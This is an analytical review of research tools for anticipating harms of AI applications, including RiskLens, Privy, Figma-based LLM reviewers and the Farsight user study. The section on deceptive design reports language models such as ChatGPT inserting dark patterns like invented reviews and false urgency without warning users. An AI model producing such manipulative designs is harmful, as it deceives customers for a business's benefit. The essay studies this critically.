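The cheating report again ranks above the report about faulty marking, even though the marking report matters more to the teacher. The cheating report scores well because the chatbot resembles her essay tutor as software, and none of the eight features records what went wrong or who was harmed.

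Tang and colleagues later added 13 features based on users' comments, including the type of harm, how the failure happened, existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. These should help, but although the harm in a past incident is known, GPT-4o has to predict what harm a new product will cause before RiskLens can look for incidents with the same harm. If the prediction is wrong, RiskLens may give a low score to the incidents that would have revealed the mistake.

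By default, the user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with links to sources. For each incident, RiskLens marks the features it has in common with her product and generates a scenario in which her product fails in a similar way. It also suggests remedies and gives initial ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which she can change. Her main task is to decide whether the conditions behind the old failure also exist in her product. Tang and colleagues point out that even an incident she rejects can be useful, for instance if it makes her realise which safeguard protects her users.

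### One model in three roles

The weights in the formula are based on GPT-4o's ratings. Tang and colleagues had it rate 50,000 product-incident pairs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factual accuracy and contextual relevance. They averaged the six ratings for each pair and rescaled the average from the 1-to-5 range to a label between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the weights to bring the formula's scores as close as possible to these labels. One of the six qualities was how well the fields of use matched, which helps explain why that feature has the second-largest weight.

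The 86.2% win rate over text similarity came from a test on 50 products not used in training. For each product, Tang and colleagues took the top five incidents from each method and paired them by rank. They removed four pairs in which both incidents were the same, which left 246. Without being told which method had chosen each incident, GPT-4o picked the formula's as more relevant in 212 of those pairs.

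Some of GPT-4o's decisions are easy to agree with. For an email marketing product, the formula found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while text similarity found one of Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous physical challenge. But for a product that helps businesses make urgent decisions, text similarity found an insurer's automated refusals of care, while the formula found a complaint about ChatGPT training on users' conversations. GPT-4o preferred the insurance case because it also involved automated decisions with serious consequences.

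The test is circular because GPT-4o supplied the features, the training labels and the final ratings. The formula was trained to predict GPT-4o's ratings, unlike the text-similarity method. If GPT-4o gives too much weight to shared technology, the formula will have learned to do the same, and GPT-4o will then rate its results more favorably.

To check GPT-4o's choices, one RiskLens researcher judged 50 of the pairs and another verified the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o on 43 pairs (86%, kappa = 0.71). Suppose GPT-4o chose the formula's incident in 43 of the 50 pairs, in line with its overall rate. Even if all seven disagreements were pairs where GPT-4o chose the formula's incident and the researchers chose the other, the researchers would still have preferred the formula's incident in 36 pairs, or 72%. The formula therefore probably finds more relevant incidents, although its advantage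 may be smaller than 86.2% suggests. Independent judges would make the check more convincing.

Two further tests used the same judge. The original formula won 128 of 150 comparisons (85.3%) on products from the following 20 months. The share classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%, so this result suggests that the formula did not depend on the products of one period. With the 13 extra features, the retrained formula won 91.4% of 245 comparisons. But Tang and colleagues had also changed GPT-4o's instructions to take account of concerns such as local law and affected groups, which some of the new features record, so the increase from 86.2% could come from the new instructions as well as from better choices.

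A newer language model might make the formula unnecessary. Tang and colleagues used the formula partly because 2,034 incident records were too many to fit in a single prompt for the model available when they designed RiskLens. They suggest that a language model could also re-rank a shortlist.

Twenty-one graduate students and researchers familiar with AI tested RiskLens. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, explored the incidents in RiskLens, and then revised the diagram if they wished. They rated their revised diagrams higher on all 11 dimensions, including clarity, completeness and confidence. But there was no control group, and nobody else rated the diagrams. People would probably prefer a revised diagram to their first attempt even if they had spent the time thinking without RiskLens.

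Their comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant said that reading the sources made a judgment that began as a gut feeling "more defensible," but also found one generated scenario "a little bit disconnected" from the incident behind it. A user could easily miss this problem because the scenario appears next to a real case, which may make it seem more credible.

*RiskRAG* (2025) also combines documented risks with generated text, but it helps developers report the risks of an AI model. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches human-written data about risks and a language model uses the results in the report. The report has to be specific to the model, easy to understand and tied to real uses. It also has to rank the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. Some of the professionals who tried AHA! had also asked for help ranking risks and finding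 ways to reduce them.

### From risks to plans

Privy (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) helps users rank risks and plan what to do about them, but only for privacy. Lee, Yang and colleagues first adapted Farsight's sequence of uses, stakeholders and harms and tried it with 11 practitioners. Some found the number of risks overwhelming. They wanted to know which part of the product caused each risk, which risks to deal with first and what to do next.

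The finished tool therefore requires more work from its user than Farsight does. The user describes her product and the data it needs, then lists intended and unintended uses and the people who would benefit from or exploit them. GPT-4.1 can suggest more uses and summarise what the product must do and what data that requires. The model then gives an example of each of 12 types of privacy risk. For a textbook tutor, one example was surveillance of students' learning histories and performance.

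A Privy user has to rate a suggested risk for relevance and severity before she can include it. She then ranks the risks and writes a plan for dealing with them. At this stage GPT-4.1 only generates questions, such as how the product could let people limit or delete the data it collects. Lee and colleagues added this friction so that users would think about the suggestions and produce their own solutions. Privy compiles the answers into a report that the user can share with colleagues.

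To find out what the language model contributed, Lee and colleagues also made a version without one, a Google Doc with the same sequence of steps, definitions of the 12 risks and a fixed set of questions. They randomly assigned 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts to one of the two versions. Each practitioner identified three risks of an imaginary product and planned how to reduce them. The product was either an assistant that summarises meetings or a feature that chooses the audience for a social media post.

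Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

| Quality of the report | With GPT-4.1 | Google Doc |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are relevant | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Risks are severe | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
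| Plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

This is better evidence than the RiskLens or BLIP studies, because the users did not judge their own work and the comparison group had a serious alternative. The Google Doc users still identified risks that the experts considered fairly relevant, which suggests a good worksheet is useful even without a language model. Their plans were weaker, with average ratings between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree".

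The practitioners rated the two versions about equally useful, and the average usability scores were almost the same, at 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100. But the experts saw a clear difference between the reports the practitioners wrote. Each practitioner had used only one version, and 12 people per group are too few to detect a small difference in ratings. The practitioners were also more confident in their plans than the experts were, rating them effective for 78% of the risks. This casts further doubt on the RiskLens participants' ratings of their own plans.

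The experts' ratings are also limited because GPT-4.1 could supply much of the text describing the risks, and the experts saw only the finished report. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect GPT-4.1's writing rather than the practitioners' understanding. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by including reports written entirely by GPT-4.1, or by asking the practitioners to assess another product without help.

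Privy's focus on privacy keeps the task manageable but leaves out many other harms. Privy would probably warn the teacher about sending private essays to a company's server. It would be less likely to help her notice the skewed feedback that Tan and colleagues found, because that is mainly a problem of unequal treatment.

### Suggested changes to the prompt

A responsible-prompting recommender suggests changes to the prompt instead of listing harms. It offers sentences to add, each based on a social value, and identifies harmful sentences to remove. For the essay tutor, it might suggest adding an instruction to judge every pupil's argument by the same standard. The teacher only has to accept or ignore each suggestion.

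*Responsible Prompting Recommendation* describes interviews with ten IT professionals, followed by 20 sessions in which IT professionals tried the recommender. The results suggest that the recommender could help novice prompt writers and make people more aware of responsible AI, and that its recommendations should be close to the user's prompt while covering a variety of values. These aims can conflict. For example, the sentences most similar to the essay tutor's prompt might all be about fair marking, while one about privacy might seem out of place even though the teacher needs it more.

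A general-purpose language model could also suggest such sentences. De Santana, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Recommend More Responsible Prompts?*, compared the recommender's suggestions with those of five language models. They report limits and bias in the models' suggestions and argue that an open-source recommender can make up for these shortcomings.

The recommender requires less of its users than any of the other tools, so it suits a prototype that took 20 minutes to build. But a teacher can accept a sentence about fairness without learning which pupils the tutor might treat unfairly or checking whether the new sentence makes any difference. Changing the prompt also can't fix problems outside it, such as a school using the tutor's comments to set final grades.

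## What can a language-model reviewer inside a design tool catch?

A designer working on an AI application may draw its screens in a program such as Figma and never touch its prompt, so a tool meant to help her has to work from the drawing. *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a Figma plug-in that uses GPT-4 for heuristic evaluation, which means checking a screen against written design rules.

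All the rules tested concern usability and layout, and the studies did not measure whether designers became more aware of AI harms. But the plug-in accepts any written rules, so a designer could paste in rules about harm. The studies give some idea of how well that would work.

### From a mockup to advice

The version of GPT-4 in the plug-in reads only text, so the plug-in first turns the mockup, an editable drawing of one screen, into a structured description. Every label, button and picture gets an entry with its name, type, wording, position, size and colour. The entries are nested like the groups in the Figma file. For the essay tutor, one entry might describe a blue "Get feedback" button, 48 units high.

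The designer then picks one or more sets of rules. Duan and colleagues tested Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a set of visual design principles called CrowdCrit, and five rules for grouping related items. The plug-in sends the rules and the description to GPT-4, which lists the violations it finds. In a second request, GPT-4 rewrites each violation as advice that states the rule, how the design falls short of it and what to change. The designer reads the advice next to a screenshot and can click the name of a button or label to select it in the mockup.

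The second request leaves out the description of the screen because including it made designers wait several minutes. GPT-4 therefore writes its advice without information about the rest of the screen. Five of the 12 designers who used the plug-in complained that the advice was too vague.

When a designer dismisses a suggestion, the plug-in includes it in the next prompt, if there is room, as an example of a mistake and asks GPT-4 to reflect on why it was wrong. For five designers, GPT-4 still repeated a dismissed criticism under a different rule. For example, after a designer dismissed the criticism that an unlabeled icon made users rely on memory, GPT-4 could flag the same icon for not matching the real world.

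The written rules made a large difference. On 12 mockups, GPT-4 reported 63 problems with the full prompts, and Duan and colleagues judged 38 of them helpful. When they removed the rules and told GPT-4 only to look for "usability issues" and the like, it reported 50 problems, of which 14 were helpful. A request for general feedback produced 24 helpful ones. For a review of harms, writing specific rules would probably work better than just asking the model to look for harms.

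The choice of model mattered too. With the same mockups and rules, PaLM 2, the model behind Farsight, reported 12 problems, and three of those reports were helpful. GPT-3.5 reported 228, mostly by applying one rule to every item of the same type, and 23 were helpful.

### How good the advice was

In the largest test, three designers rated GPT-4's suggestions for 51 phone screens. They rated 52% of the suggestions accurate, 19% partially accurate and 29% inaccurate, and found 49% helpful or very helpful. But they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.11 for accuracy and 0.10 for helpfulness), so three other designers could easily have produced different percentages.

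To compare GPT-4 with people, Duan and colleagues asked 12 design experts to look for violations by hand on 12 screens, with six experts reviewing each screen. Together, the experts and GPT-4 found 100 distinct problems. The experts alone found 62, GPT-4 alone found nine, and both found the other 29.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's reported problems that are worth reporting. It was 0.603 (38 of 63) for GPT-4 and 0.829 for the average expert. Recall is the share of all known problems that a reviewer finds. It was 0.380 (38 of 100) for GPT-4 and 0.336 for the average expert. GPT-4 therefore found slightly more problems than the average expert but raised many more false alarms. The experts together found 91 of the 100 problems, so the plug-in is a poor substitute for a group of reviewers, but it could help a designer who would otherwise have none.

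GPT-4 and the experts also found different kinds of problems. GPT-4 was good at finding small faults that people find tedious to look for, such as poor contrast, slight misalignment and unclear labels. The experts found 11 broader problems that required understanding what the screen was for. On one transaction screen, a large photograph of a person took up most of the space, and the user had to swipe up to see the details. An expert objected to hiding the information the user had come for. GPT-4 flagged only the label "Swipe up for details", for not specifying which details. Most harms are more like the problem the expert found, because they depend on what the application is for.

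Another 12 designers used the plug-in to revise three screens each. They rated 52% of its suggestions accurate before making any changes, but only 39% in later rounds, and the share they found helpful fell from 47% to 33%. Duan and colleagues think the designers had already fixed many of the real faults, so GPT-4 had fewer left to find and reported more false ones. As a prototype became safer, a larger share of a harm reviewer's warnings would probably be false too, and designers could start to ignore them.

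Nine of the 12 designers said they would use the plug-in, and most did not consider its mistakes dangerous. One expert in the earlier study said that incorrect feedback "is not a big deal as you can just dismiss it". That is reasonable for a complaint about visual alignment, because the designer can check it by looking at the screen. But if a reviewer warned the teacher that her tutor might give Black pupils less advice about evidence, she could not check the warning that way, and dismissing it could be a serious mistake.

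### What a rule about harm would need

Suppose the teacher has drawn a screen with a box for the pupil's essay, a "Get feedback" button and a panel containing a sample comment. She gives the plug-in five rules of her own. The table lists the information GPT-4 could get from the mockup and the other information it would need.

| Rule | What the mockup shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the teacher where the essay is sent | Whether there is a notice near the button | Whether the notice is true |
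| Let the teacher correct a comment before a pupil sees it | Whether there is an edit button | Whether teachers have time to use it |
| Do not let the comments decide grades | Perhaps a "grade" label | What the school does with the comments |
| Consider people who never use the tool | Almost nothing | Who the pupils and parents are, and what could happen to them |
| Give equally useful comments to all pupils | One sample comment | Comments on many essays, with different descriptions of the pupil |

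GPT-4 could make a reasonable attempt at the first two rules, which ask for a notice and a control. The other three depend on the context of use, on people who never see the screen, and on errors in the model's output. GPT-4 can't rely on the sample comment to find those errors, because the designer may have typed it herself as a placeholder. Even a real comment would reveal little, since Tan and colleagues found the skewed feedback only by comparing comments on hundreds of essays.

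Even some usability rules can't be checked from a single screen. Many of Nielsen's heuristics concern what happens over several steps, such as whether users can undo a mistake. Duan and colleagues suggest this is one reason advice based on his heuristics was the least helpful of the three sets. GPT-4 also did badly with his rule on "aesthetic and minimalist design", which they describe as vague. A rule such as "the application should be fair" would be even vaguer.

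The teacher could write down the missing information for the reviewer: who will use the tutor, whom it affects, what the school will do with the tutor's comments and how the tutor performed on a set of test essays. But the reviewer would then be working mainly from her description, much as Farsight and AHA! do, and the mockup would add little. A screen reviewer is more useful when the screen itself causes the harm, for instance by hiding information or pushing people towards a choice.

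### Reviewers that see several screens

Later reviewers can look at screenshots. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, gave GPT-4 screenshots taken as someone carried out tasks in two phone apps, one for renting a home and one for learning a language. They asked it to apply Nielsen's heuristics and compared its findings with those of five experienced freelance evaluators per app.

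GPT-4 found 73% of the known usability problems in the rental app and 77% in the language app. The five evaluators together found 57% and 63%, and a single evaluator found fewer than 20% on average. GPT-4 did much better here than in Duan and colleagues' comparison, where a group of experts found far more problems than it did.

Part of the difference may come from how Zhong and colleagues compiled their list of known problems. The list combined the findings of GPT-4, the evaluators and five research assistants, so every GPT-4 finding that the researchers accepted counted in GPT-4's favour. The evaluators' findings went on the list in the same way, but GPT-4 reported many more.

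GPT-4 also reported many more false problems than the evaluators did. Across the two apps, it found 184 real problems and 95 that the researchers did not consider problems, so about a third of its findings were false alarms. The evaluators found 147 real problems and nine false ones. In one false alarm, GPT-4 criticised the Wi-Fi symbol at the top of the phone's screen, which is not part of the app. The prompt probably encouraged false alarms, because it told GPT-4 to find at least two problems for each heuristic. A harm reviewer with a similar quota would produce warnings even for a harmless application.

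GPT-4 also lost its advantage on the most serious problems, finding nine of the 14 that the researchers rated as catastrophic for usability, while the evaluators found ten. It found six of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, such as an app's inconsistent use of "courses", "lessons" and "sessions", and the evaluators found 11. Zhong and colleagues had told GPT-4 to consider the screens in order, but it still tended to treat each one separately and often reported the same problem more than once.

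GPT-4's performance was stable when Zhong and colleagues repeated the test over three months in 2024, but language models may be less consistent in judging how serious a problem is. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and Luchs (2025) had GPT-4o review 30 open-source websites three times each. It was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed, but its severity ratings varied enough that Platt and Luchs recommend human oversight. A harm reviewer would need to judge severity well, because a designer with a long list of possible harms has to decide which to deal with first.

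More recent methods give the model more information. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reviewer that analyzes a recording of someone using an app. Unlike a still picture, a recording can show that nothing happens after a user presses a button. The reviewer applies one heuristic at a time, which produces more varied and detailed findings, then merges duplicates and ranks the results by severity.

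Other reviewers operate the interface themselves. In *UXBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models explore 41 web interfaces, including shops, dashboards and chatbots. Each model clicked, typed and switched between desktop and phone layouts, and had to try enough of the controls before it could stop. It then wrote a report, which a coding agent used to repair the interface. GPT-5.4-Mini scored the interface from 1 to 5 before and after the repairs.

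The average score before repairs was 3.27. The best reports, from GPT-5.4, raised it by 0.22, and the weakest, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised it by 0.14. These gains are small, and some of the improvement may be due to the coding agent. Scores for dashboards and chatbots stayed lower than those for pricing pages and documentation, which is discouraging because many AI prototypes are chatbots. Six people with design experience also rated the repaired pages without knowing which model had written the report. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores, although they placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside GPT-5.4 at the top.

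One of the seven qualities in the score, trust and transparency, is close to some of the harms in this field. Reports from Kimi K2.5 raised it the most, by 0.27. But the coding agent had instructions to preserve the product's purpose and the way it worked. This is sensible when testing usability advice, but in a test of harm advice it would rule out some of the most important repairs, such as removing the grade from the essay tutor or abandoning the tutor.

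### Screens that mislead people

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, steer people into choices that benefit a company at their expense. Examples include a false countdown, a box that is already ticked, and a membership that is hard to cancel. The evidence is often visible on the screen, so a reviewer inside a design tool is better placed to catch these harms than most other harms. They can also matter in AI applications. If the essay tutor had a large "Send all comments" button and a faint "Check first" link, more teachers would probably send comments they had not read.

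Language models can also introduce such patterns. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had people recruited online use ChatGPT to build a web page for an imaginary shoe shop. Participants first asked for a product page or a checkout page, then asked ChatGPT twice to improve it so that more customers would buy a certain shoe or sign up for a newsletter. They had to describe the goal in their own words without suggesting how to achieve it.

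Six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive pattern, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five each. Common examples were false discounts, invented customer reviews and claims that an offer would soon end. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that it had used "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof", but it never warned participants that the patterns could harm customers. When Krauß and colleagues asked the participants about the social implications, only four raised concerns.

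The finding applies to people who set a business goal and leave the design to ChatGPT. Krauß and colleagues collected 50 submissions and discarded 30, including incomplete ones and those where the participant had asked for a specific design change. Some of the patterns they counted are debatable, such as placing the shop's own shoe first on the page, which many people would consider ordinary selling. Because the shop did not exist, any customer review had to be invented, though ChatGPT could have pointed out that the reviews needed replacing. No human designers did the same task, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT was worse than they would have been.

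Language models can produce deceptive designs even when they are not asked to increase sales. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, generated 1,080 parts of shopping websites with four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four people with backgrounds in interaction design looked for deceptive patterns and found at least one in 55.8% of the parts. Instructions to pursue business goals such as maximising sales raised the share by 15.8 percentage points over neutral instructions, but neutral instructions still produced deceptive patterns in about half of the parts.

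This count is broad too. About a fifth of the patterns were colours meant to stir emotions, such as red on a button to create urgency. Another common pattern was a form that collected personal details without a privacy policy, though a real site might display one elsewhere on the page. But the count also included cases that are hard to defend, such as a shopping basket that did not let customers remove anything.

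Usability instructions did little to prevent deceptive patterns. When Chen and colleagues told the models to provide clear feedback, consistent controls and a satisfying experience, the share of parts with deceptive patterns fell by only 5.8 percentage points. In a second study with 216 parts, instructions based on human values worked better than usability instructions or a direct instruction to avoid deceptive designs. A design, such as a false countdown with good spacing and contrast, can therefore follow many usability rules and still manipulate people.

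Chen and colleagues also found that their reviewers could not reliably judge the first 30 parts from how they looked on a static screen, so the researchers asked the models to explain their design choices, what made each part appear, and what users could do with it. These explanations showed that some ordinary-looking sign-up forms would appear after a customer had put something in the basket, with no way to close them. A reviewer in Figma would need the same information, which the designer could supply in a sentence or two. A reviewer would need far more information to judge whether the essay tutor treats pupils equally.

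*What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) describes existing systems in which a language model uses written guidance to check new screenshots for possible deceptive designs and explains its answer. Duan and colleagues' plug-in does something similar with usability rules.

Language-model checks for dark patterns are useful but miss a lot. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns manipulate AI agents that browse the web, also tested whether language models could detect the patterns from screenshots and text. Every model correctly identified at least one pattern in 63% or more of the tasks that contained any. Step-by-step accuracy ranged from 32% to 71%, and the models had particular trouble with patterns that were not visually obvious or took several actions to get around. Language models are also unreliable at removing dark patterns. In an earlier experiment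 that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o was told to make web pages less manipulative. It removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new patterns.

Language models can often recognise deceptive designs when someone asks, so the lack of a warning from ChatGPT in the shoe-shop study does not show that they are unable to. But most of the participants saw nothing wrong and would have had little reason to ask. An automatic check would help them more than one they had to start themselves.

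### When an agent draws the screen

In Duan and colleagues' studies, a language model criticised screens that people had drawn, but models increasingly draw the screens themselves. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *FigmaEval* that AI agents have been able to create and edit designs directly in Figma since March 2026. They gave 84 design briefs, which called for 783 screens in all, to agents based on 11 models. Professional designers then compared the results without knowing which model had made them. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 68%.

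Three language models also scored the designs on 22 criteria. In individual comparisons, these scores agreed with the designers' preferences 77% of the time, so an automatic reviewer can predict fairly well which designs professionals will prefer. The criteria cover six areas: user experience, organisation of information, layout, consistency, visual presentation and the quality of the Figma file. None is about harm or deception. An agent could therefore get a high score for designing a clear and attractive essay tutor that has no indication that its comments may be wrong.

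Agents also leave the designer with less time to notice such problems. *AI Prototyper* (Salangsingha, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a Figma plug-in that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn a written request into editable screens. In a 45-minute test with computing students, the five who used the plug-in finished all four assigned screens, while the six who worked by hand finished about two each. The test was small and did not measure how long students spent editing or whether they thought about the people who would use the screens.

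Before it draws anything, AI Prototyper splits the request into a list of features, each with a stated purpose, and lets the user edit, delete or add features. Salangsingha and colleagues included this step to let users catch misunderstandings early. It would also be a good place for a harm check, because a feature such as "overall grade" or "countdown to end of offer" is easy to question while it is still a line of text. The written purpose would give a reviewer some of the context that a finished screen lacks, and the designer could remove the feature before anyone spent time on its appearance.

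## How far did Farsight raise awareness of harms?

In an experiment with 42 people, Wang and colleagues found that shortly after using Farsight, Google employees could list two or three more harms of an AI application unaided than they could before. Farsight probably caused at least some of the increase. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, whether designers would benefit as much, and whether the full version works better than Farsight Lite.

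Awareness here means the number and kinds of harms that people can list when asked. A person could become more aware in this sense and still release the application unchanged.

### The participants

Wang and colleagues recruited volunteers through Google's internal AI mailing lists and word of mouth. They received 61 responses, chose 45 people whose schedules fitted, and used the first three sessions as a trial run.

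Of the remaining 42 participants, 21 were software engineers and nine were product managers. The others were four linguists, four AI researchers, a UX researcher (who studies how people use products), a data scientist, a test engineer and a marketing specialist. Nobody had the job title "designer". All had written prompts for language models. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their experience with prompts at 2.81 on average and with responsible AI at 2.55.

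### Four applications and three tools

Each participant met one researcher, usually by video, and worked through the applications in a fixed order:

1. **Email summariser.** Participants had up to 10 minutes to list the harms of a feature that shortens and improves emails. They had no tool.
2. **Toxicity classifier.** They had up to 25 minutes, with a tool, to list the harms of a program that detects toxic posts on social media.
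3. **Article summariser.** They again had up to 10 minutes and no tool.
4. **Maths tutor.** Twenty-eight participants stayed for a fourth task of up to 25 minutes, with a different tool.

Wang and colleagues compared the lists from the first and third tasks to see what participants had learned from the tool. Both applications shorten text, so the tasks should be about equally difficult, but the change from emails to articles made it harder to repeat the first list.

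Participants saw each application's prompt and a short description of the product it was for. Before using a tool to look for harms, they did a small prompt-writing exercise meant to make the session more like real work. For example, they had to edit a classifier's prompt until the classifier stopped labelling the sentence "He is not living proof that gay conversion therapy works" as toxic.

Participants were asked to list as many harms as possible, including the most likely and most severe ones. For each harm, they had to state who could be hurt and how.

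The three tools were Farsight, Farsight Lite and a Google Doc called the Envisioning Guide. Wang and colleagues made the guide by combining Microsoft's Harms Modeling exercise with the five types of harm from Shelby and colleagues. It took readers through defining the application's purpose, describing its uses, identifying the people who would use it or be affected by it, and working out how it could harm them. It also included questions about what each group valued and definitions of 20 kinds of harm.

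The guide reasonably represents what a conscientious team could have found online at the time, but it requires much more reading than Farsight and doesn't suggest harms specific to the user's application.

Wang and colleagues divided the participants into six groups of seven:

| Tool for the toxicity classifier | Tool for the maths tutor | Length of session |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Envisioning Guide | 90 minutes |
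| Farsight | No fourth task | 60 minutes |
| Farsight Lite | Envisioning Guide | 90 minutes |
| Farsight Lite | No fourth task | 60 minutes |
| Envisioning Guide | Farsight | 90 minutes |
| Envisioning Guide | Farsight Lite | 90 minutes |

Fourteen people therefore used each tool between the two unaided tasks.

### Harms listed without help

After using Farsight, the 14 people in that group listed an average of 2.42 more harms for the article summariser than they had for the email summariser. The average rose by 3.00 among the 14 who used Farsight Lite and fell by 0.14 among the 14 who used the guide.

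These gains are large compared with the average of about six harms per task. Wang and colleagues collected 989 harms from 154 completed tasks, including tasks where participants had a tool to help them.

Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the researchers behind Farsight, rated how likely and how severe the harms were. They did not know which tool each participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly after any of the tools, but the raters often disagreed, so they could have missed a real change. If the averages did stay about the same, the extra harms were about as likely and severe as the others.

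Counting harms gives vague and specific entries equal weight. One entry for the article summariser was that a summary could combine two true facts into a false statement. Another was only that "the context can be manipulated". The first would be far more useful to a developer.

Participants could also lengthen their lists by dividing one problem into several. For example, a pupil who uses the article summariser to avoid reading might cheat on an assignment, learn less and do worse in a later job. A participant could list this as one harm or three. Farsight encourages such division because it assigns a separate harm to each stakeholder. Some of the increase may come from this, though dividing a problem can still be valuable when it makes someone think about a person they would otherwise have ignored.

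### Comparing the gains

Wang and colleagues tested whether each group's average change differed from zero. The increases after Farsight (p = 0.0028) and Lite (p = 0.0003) were statistically significant, meaning that changes this large would be very unlikely if the true average change were zero. The small decrease after the guide was not significant. However, the researchers did not test whether the gains from Farsight and Lite were larger than the change after the guide, which is necessary to compare the tools.

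Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, show how misleading this method can be. One of their examples is a trial of an anti-ageing cream, in which wrinkles improved significantly among people who used the cream (p = 0.013) but not among those given a placebo (p = 0.11). The researchers concluded that the cream worked, but the placebo group had improved too, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

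The problem gets worse with three groups. Suppose three tools work equally well, and each group has a probability *P* of showing a significant improvement. The probability that some groups show one and others do not is 3*P*(1 − *P*), which reaches 0.75 when *P* is 0.5. The particular result in the Farsight experiment, with two significant changes and one non-significant change, has a probability of 3*P*²(1 − *P*). This is highest when *P* is 2/3:

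3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/9, or about 44%

So even if the three tools were equally good, this pattern of significant and non-significant results could be quite common.

The sizes of the changes are better evidence. The published p-values and effect sizes imply that individual changes in the Farsight and Lite groups had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 2.5 harms. The average change was 2.56 harms higher after Farsight than after the guide. That difference would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance only if the standard deviation in the guide group reached about 4. That much variation seems unlikely when people list about six harms per task, although three guide users stood out because their lists became shorter. A direct test would probably favour Farsight over the guide, and Lite over the guide by a larger margin.

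A direct test still couldn't separate the benefit of Farsight from the possible drawbacks of the guide. Every participant used some tool between the two unaided tasks, so the experiment didn't measure how much people improve through practice alone. Tiredness may have hidden any effect of practice in the guide group, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide was mentally demanding and left some people with less energy for the next task. If practice added two harms and tiredness removed two, most of Farsight's apparent benefit would come from being less tiring than a long document. That would be a good reason to prefer Farsight, but it would not mean that Farsight had taught people to foresee harms.

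Session length may also have had a small effect. Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, but only within the limits of their availability. Everyone who started with the guide was in a 90-minute session, compared with half of those who started with Farsight or Lite, so people with only an hour to spare could not start with the guide. The guide users also had another long task ahead of them when they listed harms for the article summariser, and some may have saved their energy. Repeating the comparison with only the 90-minute participants would help check this, although it would leave seven people each for Farsight and Lite.

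### Farsight against Farsight Lite

For the unaided tasks, Wang and colleagues report a larger gain after Farsight Lite (3.00 harms) than after Farsight (2.42). These figures do not support the claim in their discussion that Farsight is more effective than Farsight Lite "across all measures".

The difference of 0.58 is too small to show that Lite is better. With 14 people per group and the standard deviations above, the true difference could be from about 2.5 harms in Lite's favour to about 1.4 in favour of the full version.

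There is therefore no good evidence that the Harm Envisioner, a tree diagram found only in the full version, helps people list more harms afterwards. This matters because the tree takes the most effort to use. A teacher with ten minutes to review an essay-tutor prototype might learn just as much from the sidebar.

### Harms listed with a tool open

The 28 people in the longer sessions each used the guide for one application and a version of Farsight for another. Half used the guide first and half used it second, so each tool was used equally often for the toxicity classifier and the maths tutor. Compared with the guide, participants submitted about four more harms with Farsight (p = 0.0018) and about four more with Lite (p = 0.0034). This comparison avoids the problem that Bland and Altman describe because it tests the tools against each other.

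However, Farsight and Lite users could export a list of harms that the language model had written. They then selected the harms they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers, and added any of their own. Guide users had to come up with every harm themselves and then type it or say it aloud. The published count combines the harms that people wrote with the ones they selected.

Participants did not always select the best suggestions. A published sample of the harms they submitted includes the vague warning that social media users might feel frustrated or anxious about the classifier's accuracy.

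A longer list of harms helps someone prepare for a meeting about risks, and it matters little who wrote each item. But it is weak evidence of greater awareness, because agreeing that a harm is possible is much easier than thinking of one. The unaided tasks are a better test, since participants had nothing to copy from.

Some participants did build on the suggestions. For the toxicity classifier, one person saw that moderators might use it to find hateful posts and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. They combined the two and added that hate groups who felt censored could send moderators death threats. Another noticed teachers in the list of stakeholders for the maths tutor and added that they might struggle to fit it into their lessons. Counting these additions separately would better show how much thinking Farsight prompts.

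### From system failures to people

Participants talked through their reasoning as they worked. From the transcripts of the unaided tasks, Wang and colleagues identified six approaches to finding harms. A participant could use several at once. The essay-tutor examples in this table are invented:

| Approach | Example for the essay tutor | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a failure of the system | The model misunderstands an essay | Most people began this way before they had used a tool |
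| Start with a use | A school sets final grades from the comments | More common after all three tools, especially Farsight, then Lite |
| Consider high-stakes uses | A university chooses applicants with it | More common after all three, with the guide slightly ahead of Lite |
| Consider misuse | A pupil disguises copied work with it | Farsight and Lite had a stronger influence than the guide |
| Consider indirect stakeholders | Next year's teacher relies on misleading praise | More common after all three, especially Farsight, with the guide slightly ahead of Lite |
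| Consider cascading harms | Poor advice leads to a bad exam result, which costs a pupil a college place | Farsight had the strongest influence, followed by Lite |

Cascading harms can also arise when the application works as intended. For example, if the essay tutor gives excellent advice, pupils might stop learning to revise their own work.

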